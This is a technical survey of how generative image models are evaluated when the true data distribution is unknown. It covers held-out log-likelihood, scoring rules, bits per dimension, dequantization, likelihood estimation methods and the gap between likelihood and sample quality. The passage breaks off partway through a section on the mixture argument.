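# Evaluating generated images and music when the true distribution is unknown: likelihood, human judgement and memorisation

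## What can be measured when the true distribution is unknown?

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or recordings of music, and produces new items of the same kind. Evaluating one is harder than evaluating most other machine-learning systems because there is no single correct output to compare its results with. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) says that there is no "obvious" target. With a classifier that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, an evaluator can count the mistakes, since every photograph has a right answer.

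The data distribution, p, gives the probability of each possible image or recording in the source of the examples. The model distribution, q, gives the probability that the model will generate it. (For continuous values, these are probability densities.) Nobody can write down p for photographs or songs. Researchers have only a finite set of examples, which they assume are independent draws from p. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search for the q closest to p, under some measure of discrepancy that researchers can estimate from those draws alone.

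A training set contains very few draws from the true distribution compared with the number of possible images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, so there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Countless distributions are compatible with 50,000 points in a space of that size. One of them gives each training image a probability of 1 in 50,000 and every other image a probability of zero, which fits the training images perfectly but is nearly useless.

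### Training data and held-out data

That useless distribution is an extreme case of overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the particular examples instead of the distribution behind them. The usual guard is to test the model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data but not used to fit the model. A model that has learned something about p should give these examples high probability too, while the useless distribution gives them none. Ermon and Grover, in their Stanford lecture *Evaluating Generative Models*, describe the standard procedure for models that can compute probabilities. Researchers split the data into three parts, fit the model on the training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as the size of the network, and report the result on a test set.

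This works because a model can assign a probability to an example it has never seen. It works less well for a model's output, because a generated picture belongs to neither the training set nor the test set, and there is no loss to compute on it. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) argues that the gap between training loss and test loss, the classical sign of overfitting, carries little information about what a generative model produces. Some researchers therefore define overfitting in terms of the samples. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) define a model as overfitting if its samples are closer, on average, to the training set than to the test set. They measure closeness in an embedding, the list of numbers a trained network uses to represent an image.

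### Asking for a probability and asking for a sample

A model can be used to compute the probability of a given image or to generate a new one. A density estimator is a model built to compute probabilities. In principle, a model that can do one of these tasks can also do the other, but the computation may be infeasible. Suppose a generator turns a string of r random bits into an image. The probability of a given image is the fraction of all 2^r strings that produce it, which could be found by trying every string. This is infeasible even for r = 300, because there are then more strings than atoms in the observable universe.

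A model may be able to generate samples without being able to compute their probabilities, or the reverse, and there are proofs of both cases. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) reviews the work of Michael Kearns and colleagues, who treated learning distributions as a computational problem. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they found a family of simple logic circuits, fed with random bits, for which an efficient learner can build a good generator although no efficient program can compute the probabilities. Moni Naor constructed the opposite case, in which anyone can compute the probability of an outcome, but producing a fresh valid outcome requires breaking a cryptographic function. These examples are artificial, but the models people use for pictures and sound also differ in which of the two tasks they can do, and this determines which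 tests an evaluator can apply to them.

### Which models can state a probability

*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) separates prescribed models, which specify the log-likelihood of an example (the logarithm of its probability under the model), from implicit models, which specify only a procedure for generating data.

Autoregressive models build an item one piece at a time, such as a pixel or a sound value. At each step, the network gives a probability for every possible next piece, and the model samples one. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gives the exact probability the model assigns to the whole item.

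Normalizing flows generate images by applying a reversible transformation to random noise. To find the density of an image, one runs the transformation in reverse, computes the density of the resulting noise, and corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around that point. This density too is exact, but requiring reversibility restricts the design of the network.

Variational autoencoders draw a hidden code, usually much shorter than the image, and decode it into an image. Many codes could have produced the same image, and adding up all their contributions to its likelihood takes too much computation. A second network, the encoder, therefore predicts which codes are plausible, and these are used to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how good the encoder's predictions are.

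Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator to turn noise into images and a discriminator to tell those images from real ones. Each network improves in response to the other. Neither computes the probability that the generator would produce a given image, so GANs provide no usable likelihood.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise that researchers have added to training images, then generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Like variational autoencoders, they provide a lower bound on the likelihood. One can also recast the denoising as a smooth flow and compute a likelihood by solving a differential equation, but *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that the result is typically only approximate, since both the network and the numerical solution are approximations. This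 method is also slow. According to *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), it takes far more computation than drawing a sample.

Current image generators mostly use diffusion, the closely related flow matching, or autoregression, as the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes. Many of these systems do not work on pixels. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, and autoregressive systems such as LlamaGen predict a sequence of discrete codes that a separate network turns into a picture. Even when a method gives an exact likelihood, in such a system it is the likelihood of the compressed code, which is not directly comparable with a likelihood for pixels.

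### Four things an evaluator may want

A generative model can be judged on how good its probabilities for unseen data are and on the fidelity, diversity and novelty of its samples. Fidelity is how closely individual samples resemble real examples, diversity is how much of the variety of the real data the samples cover, and novelty is how much the samples differ from the training examples. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) treat fidelity, diversity and the absence of copying, which they call generalisation, as independent qualities. Jiralerspong and colleagues call these three qualities a "trichotomy".

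Fidelity is commonly defined as the probability that a sample from q lands in the region where p has nonzero probability, and diversity as the probability that a real example lands in the region that q covers. Novelty can be measured as the share of samples that lie further than a fixed distance r from every training example, similar to the approach in *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (2026). Unlike fidelity and diversity, which compare q with p, novelty compares q with a particular training set, so it could not be calculated from p and q alone, even if both were fully known.

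A model can also cover a region without getting the proportions right. Alaa and colleagues imagine a collection of cat pictures made up mostly of orange tabbies and calicos, with a few caracals. A model that produces mostly caracals and occasionally the other cats covers everything and scores perfectly on both region-based definitions.

Three imaginary models, each set to produce images of the CIFAR-10 kind, show how far apart the four properties can be.

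The noise model picks each of the 3,072 colour values at random. Its output is always new but never recognisable. In principle it could produce any photograph, but no feasible number of samples would contain one, so its samples cover none of the variety in real photographs.

A model that always generates the same good picture has high fidelity but no diversity, and its output also counts as novel if the picture is not in the training set.

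*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) uses a lookup table to show that convincing samples do not imply a good likelihood. The table stores the training images and returns one at random, so every sample is a real photograph and the samples together are as varied as the training set, but none of them is new.

| Imaginary model | Probability for held-out images | Fidelity | Diversity | Novelty |
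|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Very low, but above zero | None | None | Complete |
| One fine picture | Zero | High | None | Complete, if the picture is not a training image |
| Lookup table | Zero | High | High | None |

In the probability column, the noise model gives every image the same tiny probability, while the other two give zero to any image they have not stored. The noise model is therefore the best of the three when judged only on held-out data. Theis and colleagues consider a variant of the lookup table that avoids these zeros by adding imperceptible noise around each stored image, but its likelihood on unseen images is still very poor.

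Other combinations are just as easy to produce. A lookup table that badly blurs each photograph before returning it has variety without fidelity. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) illustrates the same combination with samples that spread across the whole range of the data but miss the data themselves. Theis and colleagues describe a model that outputs noise 99% of the time yet gives unseen images nearly the same probabilities as a good density estimator does.

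None of this would matter if the model were perfect, with q equal to p. Its samples would be as good and as varied as real data, and would repeat training images no more often than new real data do. Real models fall short of this in different ways.

*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) trained a diffusion model on 38,781 brain scan slices from 1,251 patients and compared 500 of its outputs with 500 real slices. The two sets were difficult to tell apart by eye, but coverage, the share of real slices with a generated slice in their neighbourhood, was only 38%. It was 97% when the comparison set consisted of real slices from other patients. The model therefore had good fidelity but poor diversity. Replacing half of the generated slices with barely altered copies of real ones greatly improved both scores, raising coverage to 98% and reducing the measured distance between the real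 and generated sets from 0.073 to 0.017.

Only the separate check for near-copies detected the change, with the rate rising from 1% to 51%. The 1% for the untouched model may understate copying, because the check compared the outputs with just 500 of the 38,781 training slices and could have missed copies of many of the others.

### Which use needs which property

Ermon and Grover's key question is "What is the task that you care about?", and the answer determines which of the four properties matters. Compression depends on probabilities. A compression scheme built on q needs about −log₂ q(x) bits to store an image x, so an image with a tiny probability under q takes many bits, and an image with probability zero cannot be stored at all. As Theis and colleagues note, such a scheme needs sufficient probability on all plausible images. How the model's samples look is irrelevant, because compression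 doesn't use them. By contrast, for some kinds of image repair, such as filling a hole in a photograph, one plausible patch may be enough, and it does not matter how many others the model could have produced.

Fidelity matters most in image synthesis, where people want pictures to look at, and Theis and colleagues accept visual judgement as clearly appropriate there. Diversity matters when someone wants more than one picture. Novelty is easy to forget because a viewer who has not seen the training set cannot tell when an image is copied from it, but Jiralerspong and colleagues point to the copyright risk when a generator reproduces someone's existing work.

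Synthetic medical data have to meet the strictest requirements. Hospitals and researchers want to share artificial records in place of real ones, and a copied record reveals the patient it came from. Alaa and colleagues found that some well-known models scored well on fidelity and diversity only because they had memorised real samples, which makes them unsuitable for this purpose. They propose checking each synthetic record and discarding those that look unrealistic or copied, a method they tried on clinical data for COVID-19 patients. Diversity is just as important when the aim is to supply extra examples of rare diseases. A generator that reaches only 38% of the real variation, like the one for brain scans, may well miss the unusual cases doctors need.

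In materials design, novelty matters for discovery rather than privacy. A program that proposes crystals already in its training set has discovered nothing, and unrealistic crystals are not useful either. *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* discusses the Transport Novelty Distance, which penalises both failures in one number. Computing it requires a threshold for what counts as memorised and a tuned weight for how heavily to penalise memorisation relative to poor quality. The right choice of both depends on what the materials are for.

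## Why is held-out log-likelihood the standard score for density estimators?

The quality of a model's probabilities is the only one of the four properties that an evaluator can score without sampling from the model. The usual score is the average log-likelihood on held-out data, which Theis and colleagues describe as the de facto standard for density estimation. It ranks models by how far they are from the data distribution, even though that distribution is unknown.

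### Log-likelihood and KL divergence

Write E_p for the average over draws from p. Because log q(x) = log p(x) − log(p(x)/q(x)),

E_p[log q(x)] = E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log(p(x)/q(x))] = −H(p) − KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which is the average log-loss that would remain for someone who knew p exactly. KL(p‖q), the KL divergence, is the average extra loss from using q instead. It is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, and therefore

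−KL(p‖q) = E_p[log(q(x)/p(x))] ≤ E_p[q(x)/p(x) − 1] ≤ 0,

with equality only when q and p are the same distribution.

The entropy depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model. If one model's expected log-likelihood is 5 nats higher than another's, its KL divergence from the data is therefore exactly 5 nats lower. An evaluator can estimate the expected log-likelihood without knowing the true distribution p by averaging the model's log-likelihood over held-out images, which are draws from p. But the evaluator cannot separate the entropy from the KL divergence, so the score shows which of two models is closer to p without showing how close the better one is.

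A biased coin makes the arithmetic easy to check. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.7, and compare three models of it.

| Model's probability of heads | Expected score (nats per toss) | KL divergence (nats) | Expected code length (bits per toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the truth) | −0.611 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 0.6 | −0.632 | 0.022 | 0.912 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.154 | 1.103 |

The score for the second row is 0.7 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.4. The scores are expected values, but a real test has a limited number of tosses. If ten tosses gave six heads, the model with 0.6 would score higher than the true model with 0.7. The expected gap between those two models reaches twice its standard error after about 350 tosses.

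### Why the logarithm?

Averaging probabilities instead of their logarithms would be simpler, but it would give the wrong model the highest score. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, a model that gives heads probability q would have an expected score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the top-scoring model would treat tails as impossible.

Statisticians worked on this problem long before generative models existed, partly because they needed to grade weather forecasters' probabilities. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome comes from a distribution F gets the best expected score by forecasting F. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse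 expected score. The identity above shows that the logarithmic score is strictly proper, since the KL divergence is zero only when the forecast matches the true distribution.

Many other rules are strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces their general theory from McCarthy's 1956 work on finite sets of outcomes to Gneiting and Raftery's complete characterisation in 2007. A well-known example is the quadratic score. For the coin, it penalises a model by the squared difference between its probability of heads, q, and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The expected penalty is (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is also lowest when q is the true probability, 0.7.

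Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, points out that these rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the coin's true probability of heads is 0.7, and two bad models put it at 0.9 and 0.48. The quadratic score ranks 0.9 higher because it is nearer to 0.7. The logarithmic score ranks 0.48 higher, with a KL divergence of 0.099 nats against 0.154 for 0.9, because a model that gives tails a probability of only 0.1 is penalised heavily each time tails comes up. Since every real image model is imperfect, propriety alone is not enough to decide which rule to use.

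The logarithmic score is distinctive because it is local, meaning that it depends only on q(x), the probability the model gave to the observed image x. The quadratic score is 2q(x) minus the sum of q(y)² over every possible image y, and for CIFAR-10 that sum has 256 to the power 3,072 terms.

According to *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014), the logarithmic score goes back to Good in 1952, and Bernardo showed in 1979 that it is essentially the only local proper rule when there are more than two outcomes. Bernardo's 1979 paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, is about the design of experiments and shows that choosing the experiment with the most expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility.

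Suppose the score is a smooth function f of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. For the rule to be proper, the sum of p_i f(q_i) over all outcomes i must be highest at q = p, among all q that add up to 1. This requires p_i f′(p_i) to be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, that can hold for every p only if t × f′(t) is constant, so f must be a multiple of log t plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition is much weaker because it only links t with 1 − t. The quadratic score also satisfies it, so the coin has more than one local rule.

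*Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) relaxes locality slightly, considering rules that may also use the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome. The simplest, the Hyvärinen score, works even if the density is known only up to a constant factor, so it can score models whose probabilities nobody can normalise.

Du gives another reason to prefer the logarithm. Changing the scale of the data smoothly, for instance from brightness to log brightness, adds the same amount to every model's log density at a given point, so the differences between models stay the same. The other rules Du considers can rank the models differently after such a change.

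### Compression and bits per dimension

The logarithmic score also measures compression. A lossless compressor built on q needs about −log₂ q(x) bits for an image x, so the average length of its files is the negative log-likelihood in bits. By the identity, files take H(p) bits on average if the compressor uses the true distribution, and KL(p‖q) more if it uses q. In the last column of the coin table, a compressor built on 0.9 uses 1.103 bits per toss, which is more than the one bit needed to write down each toss as a 0 or a 1.

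For images, researchers divide the number of bits by the number of values in the image, D, to get bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ q(x) / D.

A lower number of bits per dimension is better. An uncompressed colour value takes 8 bits, as does one encoded with a model that gives all 256 levels equal probability. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a difference of only 0.01 bits per dimension adds up to about 31 bits, so the better model gives a typical test image almost two billion times as much probability.

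*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) tested the link to compression directly. Its best model scores 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and a working compressor built on that model used 2.37, which reduces an image from 3,072 bytes to about 910. FLIF, a conventional lossless image format, used 4.14 bits per dimension, or about 1,590 bytes. The compressor needs a stock of extra bits to start and must decode images in a fixed order, which makes it inefficient for compressing a single image.

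Code length also explains which images get high likelihoods. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) sorted CIFAR-10 test images by log-likelihood under a flow model and found that the simple ones ranked highest. A plain background is easier to predict than a busy one, so it takes fewer bits to store.

### Why the data must be held out

The identity concerns an average over fresh draws from p. Training images are also draws from p, but the model was fitted to those particular draws, so its average score on them is too high. Suppose someone tosses the coin ten times, sees eight heads, and fits a model that gives heads probability 0.8. On those ten tosses, the model scores an average of −0.500 nats per toss, while the true distribution scores −0.526. On new tosses, the model's expected score is −0.639, against −0.611 for the true distribution.

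A compressor built on a lookup table of 50,000 training images can encode any of them in under 16 bits, because it only has to store the image's position in the table. But the table gives probability zero to held-out images, and a single one makes the average log-likelihood minus infinity.

Holding data out removes this bias but leaves the sampling error of a finite test set. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that, without further assumptions, no finite number of held-out examples is enough to decide reliably which of two models has the lower KL divergence.

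The proof uses two distributions that agree except on two rare outcomes, A and B. Under one, A has a probability of, say, one in a million and B has a probability much closer to zero. Under the other, these probabilities are swapped. A test set of 10,000 examples will most likely contain neither A nor B, so both distributions get the same score whichever is the true one. Yet the KL divergence between them can be arbitrarily large, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

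This is a worst case over all conceivable models, and it depends on log-losses that can be arbitrarily large. A model of 8-bit images can rule these out by drawing from uniform noise 1% of the time. Its loss on any image then exceeds 8 bits per dimension by at most about 7 bits in total, and its loss on ordinary images rises by at most 0.01 nats. With bounded losses, the average converges as the test set grows. Aiyer and colleagues also show that log-likelihood can reliably rank models by a different distance, total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, if at least one of the models is already close to the truth at every point. Reported scores are thus trustworthy measures of how a model treats common images, but less so for images too rare to appear in the test set.

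### Continuous densities and 8-bit pixels

Many models, including normalizing flows and diffusion models, treat colour values as continuous and give each image a density, but digital images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. This mismatch lets a model score very well without learning anything about images.

A model can exploit the fact that colour values are whole numbers by placing an identical narrow spike of density at each of the 256 values and zero density between them. If each spike is a thousandth of a unit wide, its density is 1,000/256, or about 3.9, and the model scores −1.97 bits per dimension. That is far better than any real model's score, although this model assigns every image the same probability. Spikes a millionth of a unit wide give −11.9, and narrower spikes improve the score without limit. Testing on held-out images doesn't prevent this, because their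 colour values are whole numbers too.

The remedy is dequantization, in which the evaluator adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each colour value so that the values fill the gaps between whole numbers. A value of 130 might become 130.42. The spikes no longer raise the score, because the noisy values nearly always land between them, where the density is zero.

Theis and colleagues show that the score on noisy images is also meaningful for the original ones. Let P(x) be the true probability of the whole-number image x, let u be the noise, and let q be the model's density. One can turn q into a probability for x by adding up the density over the small cube of noisy images that x can become:

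Q(x) = ∫ q(x + u) du.

Then the expected score on noisy data satisfies

Σ P(x) ∫ log q(x + u) du ≤ Σ P(x) log ∫ q(x + u) du = Σ P(x) log Q(x).

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms of several numbers is never more than the logarithm of their average. If the density is 0.5 on half of a cube and 1.5 on the other half, the average logarithm is −0.14, while the logarithm of the average is zero. The two sides are equal only when the density is constant within each cube. For any density, the expected score on dequantized data is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a discrete model of the 8-bit images.

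Researchers often rescale the colour values before training, which changes the density, so they have to correct the score. *StAD* (2026) includes an offset for this in its formula for bits per dimension. The offset is 8 for values scaled from 0 to 1, and 7 for values scaled from −1 to 1. Autoregressive models that assign probabilities directly to the 256 levels need neither the noise nor the offset.

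Uniform noise is simple but makes the bound looser than necessary, because a smooth density is not constant inside a cube. Variational dequantization instead trains a second model to choose the noise. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, argue that this extra training is computationally intensive and hard to do well. They also point out that diffusion models are usually trained on images with Gaussian noise but tested on images with uniform noise, which worsens their scores. Their method uses the same small "warm-up" noise in training and testing.

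### Computing a likelihood indirectly

Variational autoencoders, which decode an image from a hidden code z, provide only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. To derive it, write r(z|x) for the codes that the encoder considers plausible for x, q(z) for the distribution from which the model draws codes, and q(z|x) for the codes that could really have produced x. Then

log q(x) = E_r[log q(x|z)] − KL(r(z|x)‖q(z)) + KL(r(z|x)‖q(z|x)).

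The last term measures the encoder's error. Nobody can compute it, but it is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on log q(x), called the variational bound or evidence lower bound. This bound is the average log-probability of reconstructing x from its code, minus a penalty for how much the encoder's distribution over codes differs from the one the model samples codes from.

For diffusion models, the hidden code is the series of increasingly noisy versions of the image. The encoder is the process that adds the noise, so it needs no training. The bound can still be loose. Shen and colleagues scored the same CIFAR-10 model at 2.69 bits per dimension with the usual variational bound and at 2.50 with a bound they derived. That difference is larger than the gap between many published models.

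Diffusion and flow-matching models offer another route, through the differential equation that carries noise to images smoothly. Suppose a point x moves with velocity v(x, t), where t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image). Where the flow spreads neighbouring points apart, the density around them falls, and where it draws them together, the density rises. The exact rule is

d log q(x(t))/dt = −Tr(∂v/∂x),

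where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix of derivatives of v. To get the log-likelihood of an image, one runs the flow backwards until the image has become noise, computes the log density of that noise, and subtracts the trace accumulated between noise and image.

The trace takes the most computation, because the matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 diagonal entries and each must be computed separately. Hutchinson's estimator avoids this by multiplying the matrix on both sides by a random vector, which gives the right trace on average. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* uses two such vectors per evaluation. *StAD* is faster still because it trains a network to supply the trace, and it evaluates the equation about a quarter as often as the one-vector estimator. Its average scores differ from the estimator's by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10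 and 0.07 on ImageNet-32, a set of varied photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. An error of 0.07 is small for many purposes but could change the order of two closely matched models.

GANs have neither an encoder nor a reversible flow. More computation would not solve their problem, because a GAN that turns 10 random numbers into a 784-pixel image can reach only a 10-dimensional surface in the space of images. The density is infinite on that surface and zero everywhere else. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) added a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to the generator's output to give every image some density, then estimated that density with annealed importance sampling (Neal, 2001).

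Drawing codes at random and checking how well each explains a test image would work in principle, but almost every code yields an unrelated image. Annealed importance sampling approaches the right codes gradually. It starts with a random code z and a weight of 1, and introduces the test image through the distributions

f_t(z) = q(z) q(x|z)^β_t,

where β_t rises in small steps from 0 to 1. At each step the program multiplies the weight by f_t(z)/f_{t−1}(z), then moves z by a random step that leaves the current distribution unchanged. The average of the final weights is an unbiased estimate of q(x). It is accurate because each step compares two distributions that are nearly the same. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 intermediate distributions and 16 independent runs.

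They checked the method on images the models had generated themselves, for which the true code is known. Running the procedure in reverse from that code gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood, and running it forward gives a lower bound. The two bounds were within about 1.5 nats of each other for five of their six models and within about 10 nats for the sixth.

The models were trained on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The larger variational autoencoder scored 991 nats on test images and the larger GAN 627. On training images the scores were 1,299 and 648, which would have put the autoencoder's lead at 651 nats instead of 364. The GAN also got the proportions of the digits wrong, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples. But getting a digit's frequency wrong by a factor of ten can lower the score by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so most of the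 gap must have come from elsewhere. For some training digits, the method found no code that made the GAN reproduce them, which suggests that the GAN had missed some ways of writing them.

The absolute figures depend heavily on the added noise. An autoencoder that could set its own noise level for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats. In bits per dimension, the unit used now, 991 nats is about 6.2, whereas *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) reports 0.94 on MNIST with a normalizing flow. The comparison between the fixed-noise autoencoder and the GAN is fair because both had the same kind of noise, but neither number is much of a guide to how well one could model handwritten digits.

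### The failure of Parzen window estimates

Before this work, most researchers scored GANs with Parzen window estimates, also called kernel density estimates, which require only samples from the model. The evaluator draws many samples, commonly 10,000, and centres a narrow Gaussian on each one. The average of these Gaussians is a density, and the evaluator computes the log-likelihood of the test images under it.

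In high dimensions the samples are too sparse for this to work. Almost no test image has a sample close to it, so the evaluator has to use wide bumps, and the resulting density approximates the model's poorly. Theis and colleagues tried the method on a Gaussian distribution fitted to patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, where they could compute the true log-likelihood. The estimate was still far from the true value even with a very large number of samples.

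They also collected Parzen estimates for models of MNIST. Higher estimates are supposed to be better. A GAN scored 225 nats and an early diffusion model 220. Samples from the true distribution scored 243, but k-means scored highest, at 313. K-means is a simple method that sorts the training images into groups and represents each group by its average. Used as a generative model, it picks one of these averages at random.

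K-means scores higher than real digits because averaging removes the quirks of individual digits. The expected squared distance from a new digit to a random member of its group is twice that to the group's average, so bumps centred on the averages tend to be nearer to the test images than bumps centred on real digits. But the model can produce only the stored averages, so it gives any other image a probability of zero, and its real log-likelihood on test data is minus infinity.

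Wu and colleagues compared Parzen estimates with annealed importance sampling on the same noisy models, using a million samples for each Parzen estimate. The number after each name is the length of the hidden code. A moment-matching network is a generator trained to reproduce the statistics of the data.

| Model of MNIST | Parzen estimate (nats) | Annealed importance sampling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
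| Variational autoencoder, 50 | 351 | 991 |
| Variational autoencoder, 10 | 409 | 705 |
| GAN, 50 | 300 | 627 |
| GAN, 10 | 260 | 329 |
| Moment-matching network, 50 | 277 | 593 |
| Moment-matching network, 10 | 263 | 347 |

Both methods tend to underestimate the log-likelihood, so the higher figure is more accurate. The Parzen estimates rank the smaller autoencoder above the larger one, although the smaller one is 286 nats worse. They also shrink the difference between the two moment-matching networks from 247 nats to about 15. More samples would hardly have helped, since the estimates levelled off as the number of samples grew.

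### Recent results

The table below gives the test scores, in bits per dimension, of some well-known models and the best recent ones. The numbers after ImageNet are the image width and height in pixels.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-32 | ImageNet-64 | ImageNet-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN (autoregressive, 2016) | 3.03 | 3.83 | 3.57 | |
| Glow (normalizing flow, 2018) | 3.35 | 4.09 | 3.81 | |
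| Flow matching (2022) | 2.99 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 2.90 |
| TarFlow (normalizing flow, 2024) | | | 2.99 | |
| Cascaded diffusion (2025) | **2.35** | 3.32 | 2.95 | 2.64 |
| Diffusion with warm-up noise (2025) | 2.50 | **3.01** | **2.91** | **2.59** |

*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TarFlow, which cuts an image into patches and transforms them one after another with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It was the first model to get below 3 bits per dimension on ImageNet-64. The cascaded diffusion model splits an image into a coarse version and several layers of finer detail, and models each layer given the coarser ones. Because the split preserves volume, the log-likelihoods of the layers add up to that of the image. Shen and colleagues hold the best scores on all three sizes of ImageNet, and their model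 needed only about 300,000 training steps, where earlier ones had often taken millions.

Two papers from 2026 improve on their own baselines on CIFAR-10, but neither reaches 2.35. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* lowers a variational autoencoder's score from 2.51 to 2.43, and *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* lowers a flow-matching model's score from 2.99 to 2.85.

Not all of these numbers are comparable, because ImageNet-32 has two releases whose photographs were shrunk differently. The newer images are smoother and easier to predict. Shen and colleagues list scores for one earlier diffusion model of 3.69 on the original release and 3.44 on the newer one. The entropy H(p) cancels only when two models are scored on the same data, so part of the improvement from PixelCNN's 3.83 to 3.01 comes from the change of data.

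The choice of bound matters even more. With the usual variational bound, the model of Shen and colleagues scores 3.53 on ImageNet-32, which is worse than the cascaded model's 3.32. It scores a record 3.01 with their new bound, whose derivation neglects an error term that shrinks with the smallest noise level. Actual compression is a useful check because it measures the length of real files. Shen and colleagues report it only for CIFAR-10, where their compressor used 2.57 bits per dimension, between the 2.50 from their new bound and the 2.69 from the variational one.

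## Why can a model with a high likelihood produce poor samples, and the reverse?

In image models, likelihood and sample quality often don't improve together, although a perfect model would have both the highest possible likelihood and flawless samples. The log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image is a sum over 3,072 colour values, and this total is so large that a change to the model can ruin nearly every sample while barely affecting the score.

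### The mixture argument

Aäron van den Oord and Joni Dambre published a short proof of this in 2015, which Theis and colleagues took further. Start with a good density estimator, g, and a useless model, n, that outputs random noise. Combine them into a model that uses g for 1% of its samples and n for the other 99%:

q(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x).

Out of a hundred samples, about 99 will be static. The likelihood score, however, depends only on the probabilities of real images. Since n(x) cannot be negative, q(x) is at least 0.01 g(x), and taking logarithms gives

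log q(x) ≥ log g(x) − log 100.

The mixture therefore loses at most log 100 on any image, which is about 4.61 nats or 6.64 bits. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Researchers usually report scores to two decimals, so the loss would rarely change the reported score. A model with 2.35 bits per dimension and one with 3.35 differ by more than 2,100 nats per image.

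Even a model that drew only one sample in a billion from g would lose 20.7 nats, or just under 0.01 bits per dimension. The loss is relatively smaller for larger images, because log g(x) grows roughly in proportion to the number of values while log 100 stays the same. The 1% mixture loses 0.008 bits per dimension on an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and 0.0001 on a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels.

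The same mixture is nevertheless far from the real data in total variation, the largest gap in any event's probability. Real data produce a recognisable photograph almost every time and the mixture at most about 1% of the time, so the total variation is at least about 0.99 out of a possible 1. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), with the KL divergence in nats, but this guarantees nothing once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, or 0.001 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. To guarantee a total variation below 0.1, a model would need a KL divergence below 0.02 nats, or about 0.00001 bits per dimension. The best published models differ from one another by thousands of times that amount.

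Small faults in an ordinary model can have the same effect as artificially switching between a good generator and pure noise. Suppose an autoregressive model picks a completely random colour value 0.1% of the time. This lowers its log-likelihood by at most 0.0014 bits per dimension. Yet an image of 3,072 values will contain about three random ones on average, and 95% of images will contain at least one. The damage may also spread, because the model predicts each later value from the earlier ones and was not trained on images with such errors. A likelihood test does not reveal this spread, because the model is always given the true earlier values.

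### Good samples with a poor likelihood

The reverse case is Theis and colleagues' lookup table with imperceptible noise. It places a narrow Gaussian on each of the N training images x₁, …, x_N:

c(x) = (1/N) Σ N(x; x_i, ε²I).

With a standard deviation ε of one grey level out of 256, every sample looks like a real photograph.

If a test image differs from its nearest training image by 30 grey levels per colour value (root mean square), the Gaussian's exponent adds 30²/2 = 450 nats per value to the negative log-likelihood. The total is about 650 bits per dimension, whereas storing the image uncompressed takes only 8. Widening the Gaussians to ε = 30 gives the best score possible for this test image, about 7.0 bits per dimension, but every sample then has heavy visible grain, so no single width gives both clean samples and a good likelihood.

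Theis and colleagues then combine the two ideas by replacing the noise in the mixture with these near-copies:

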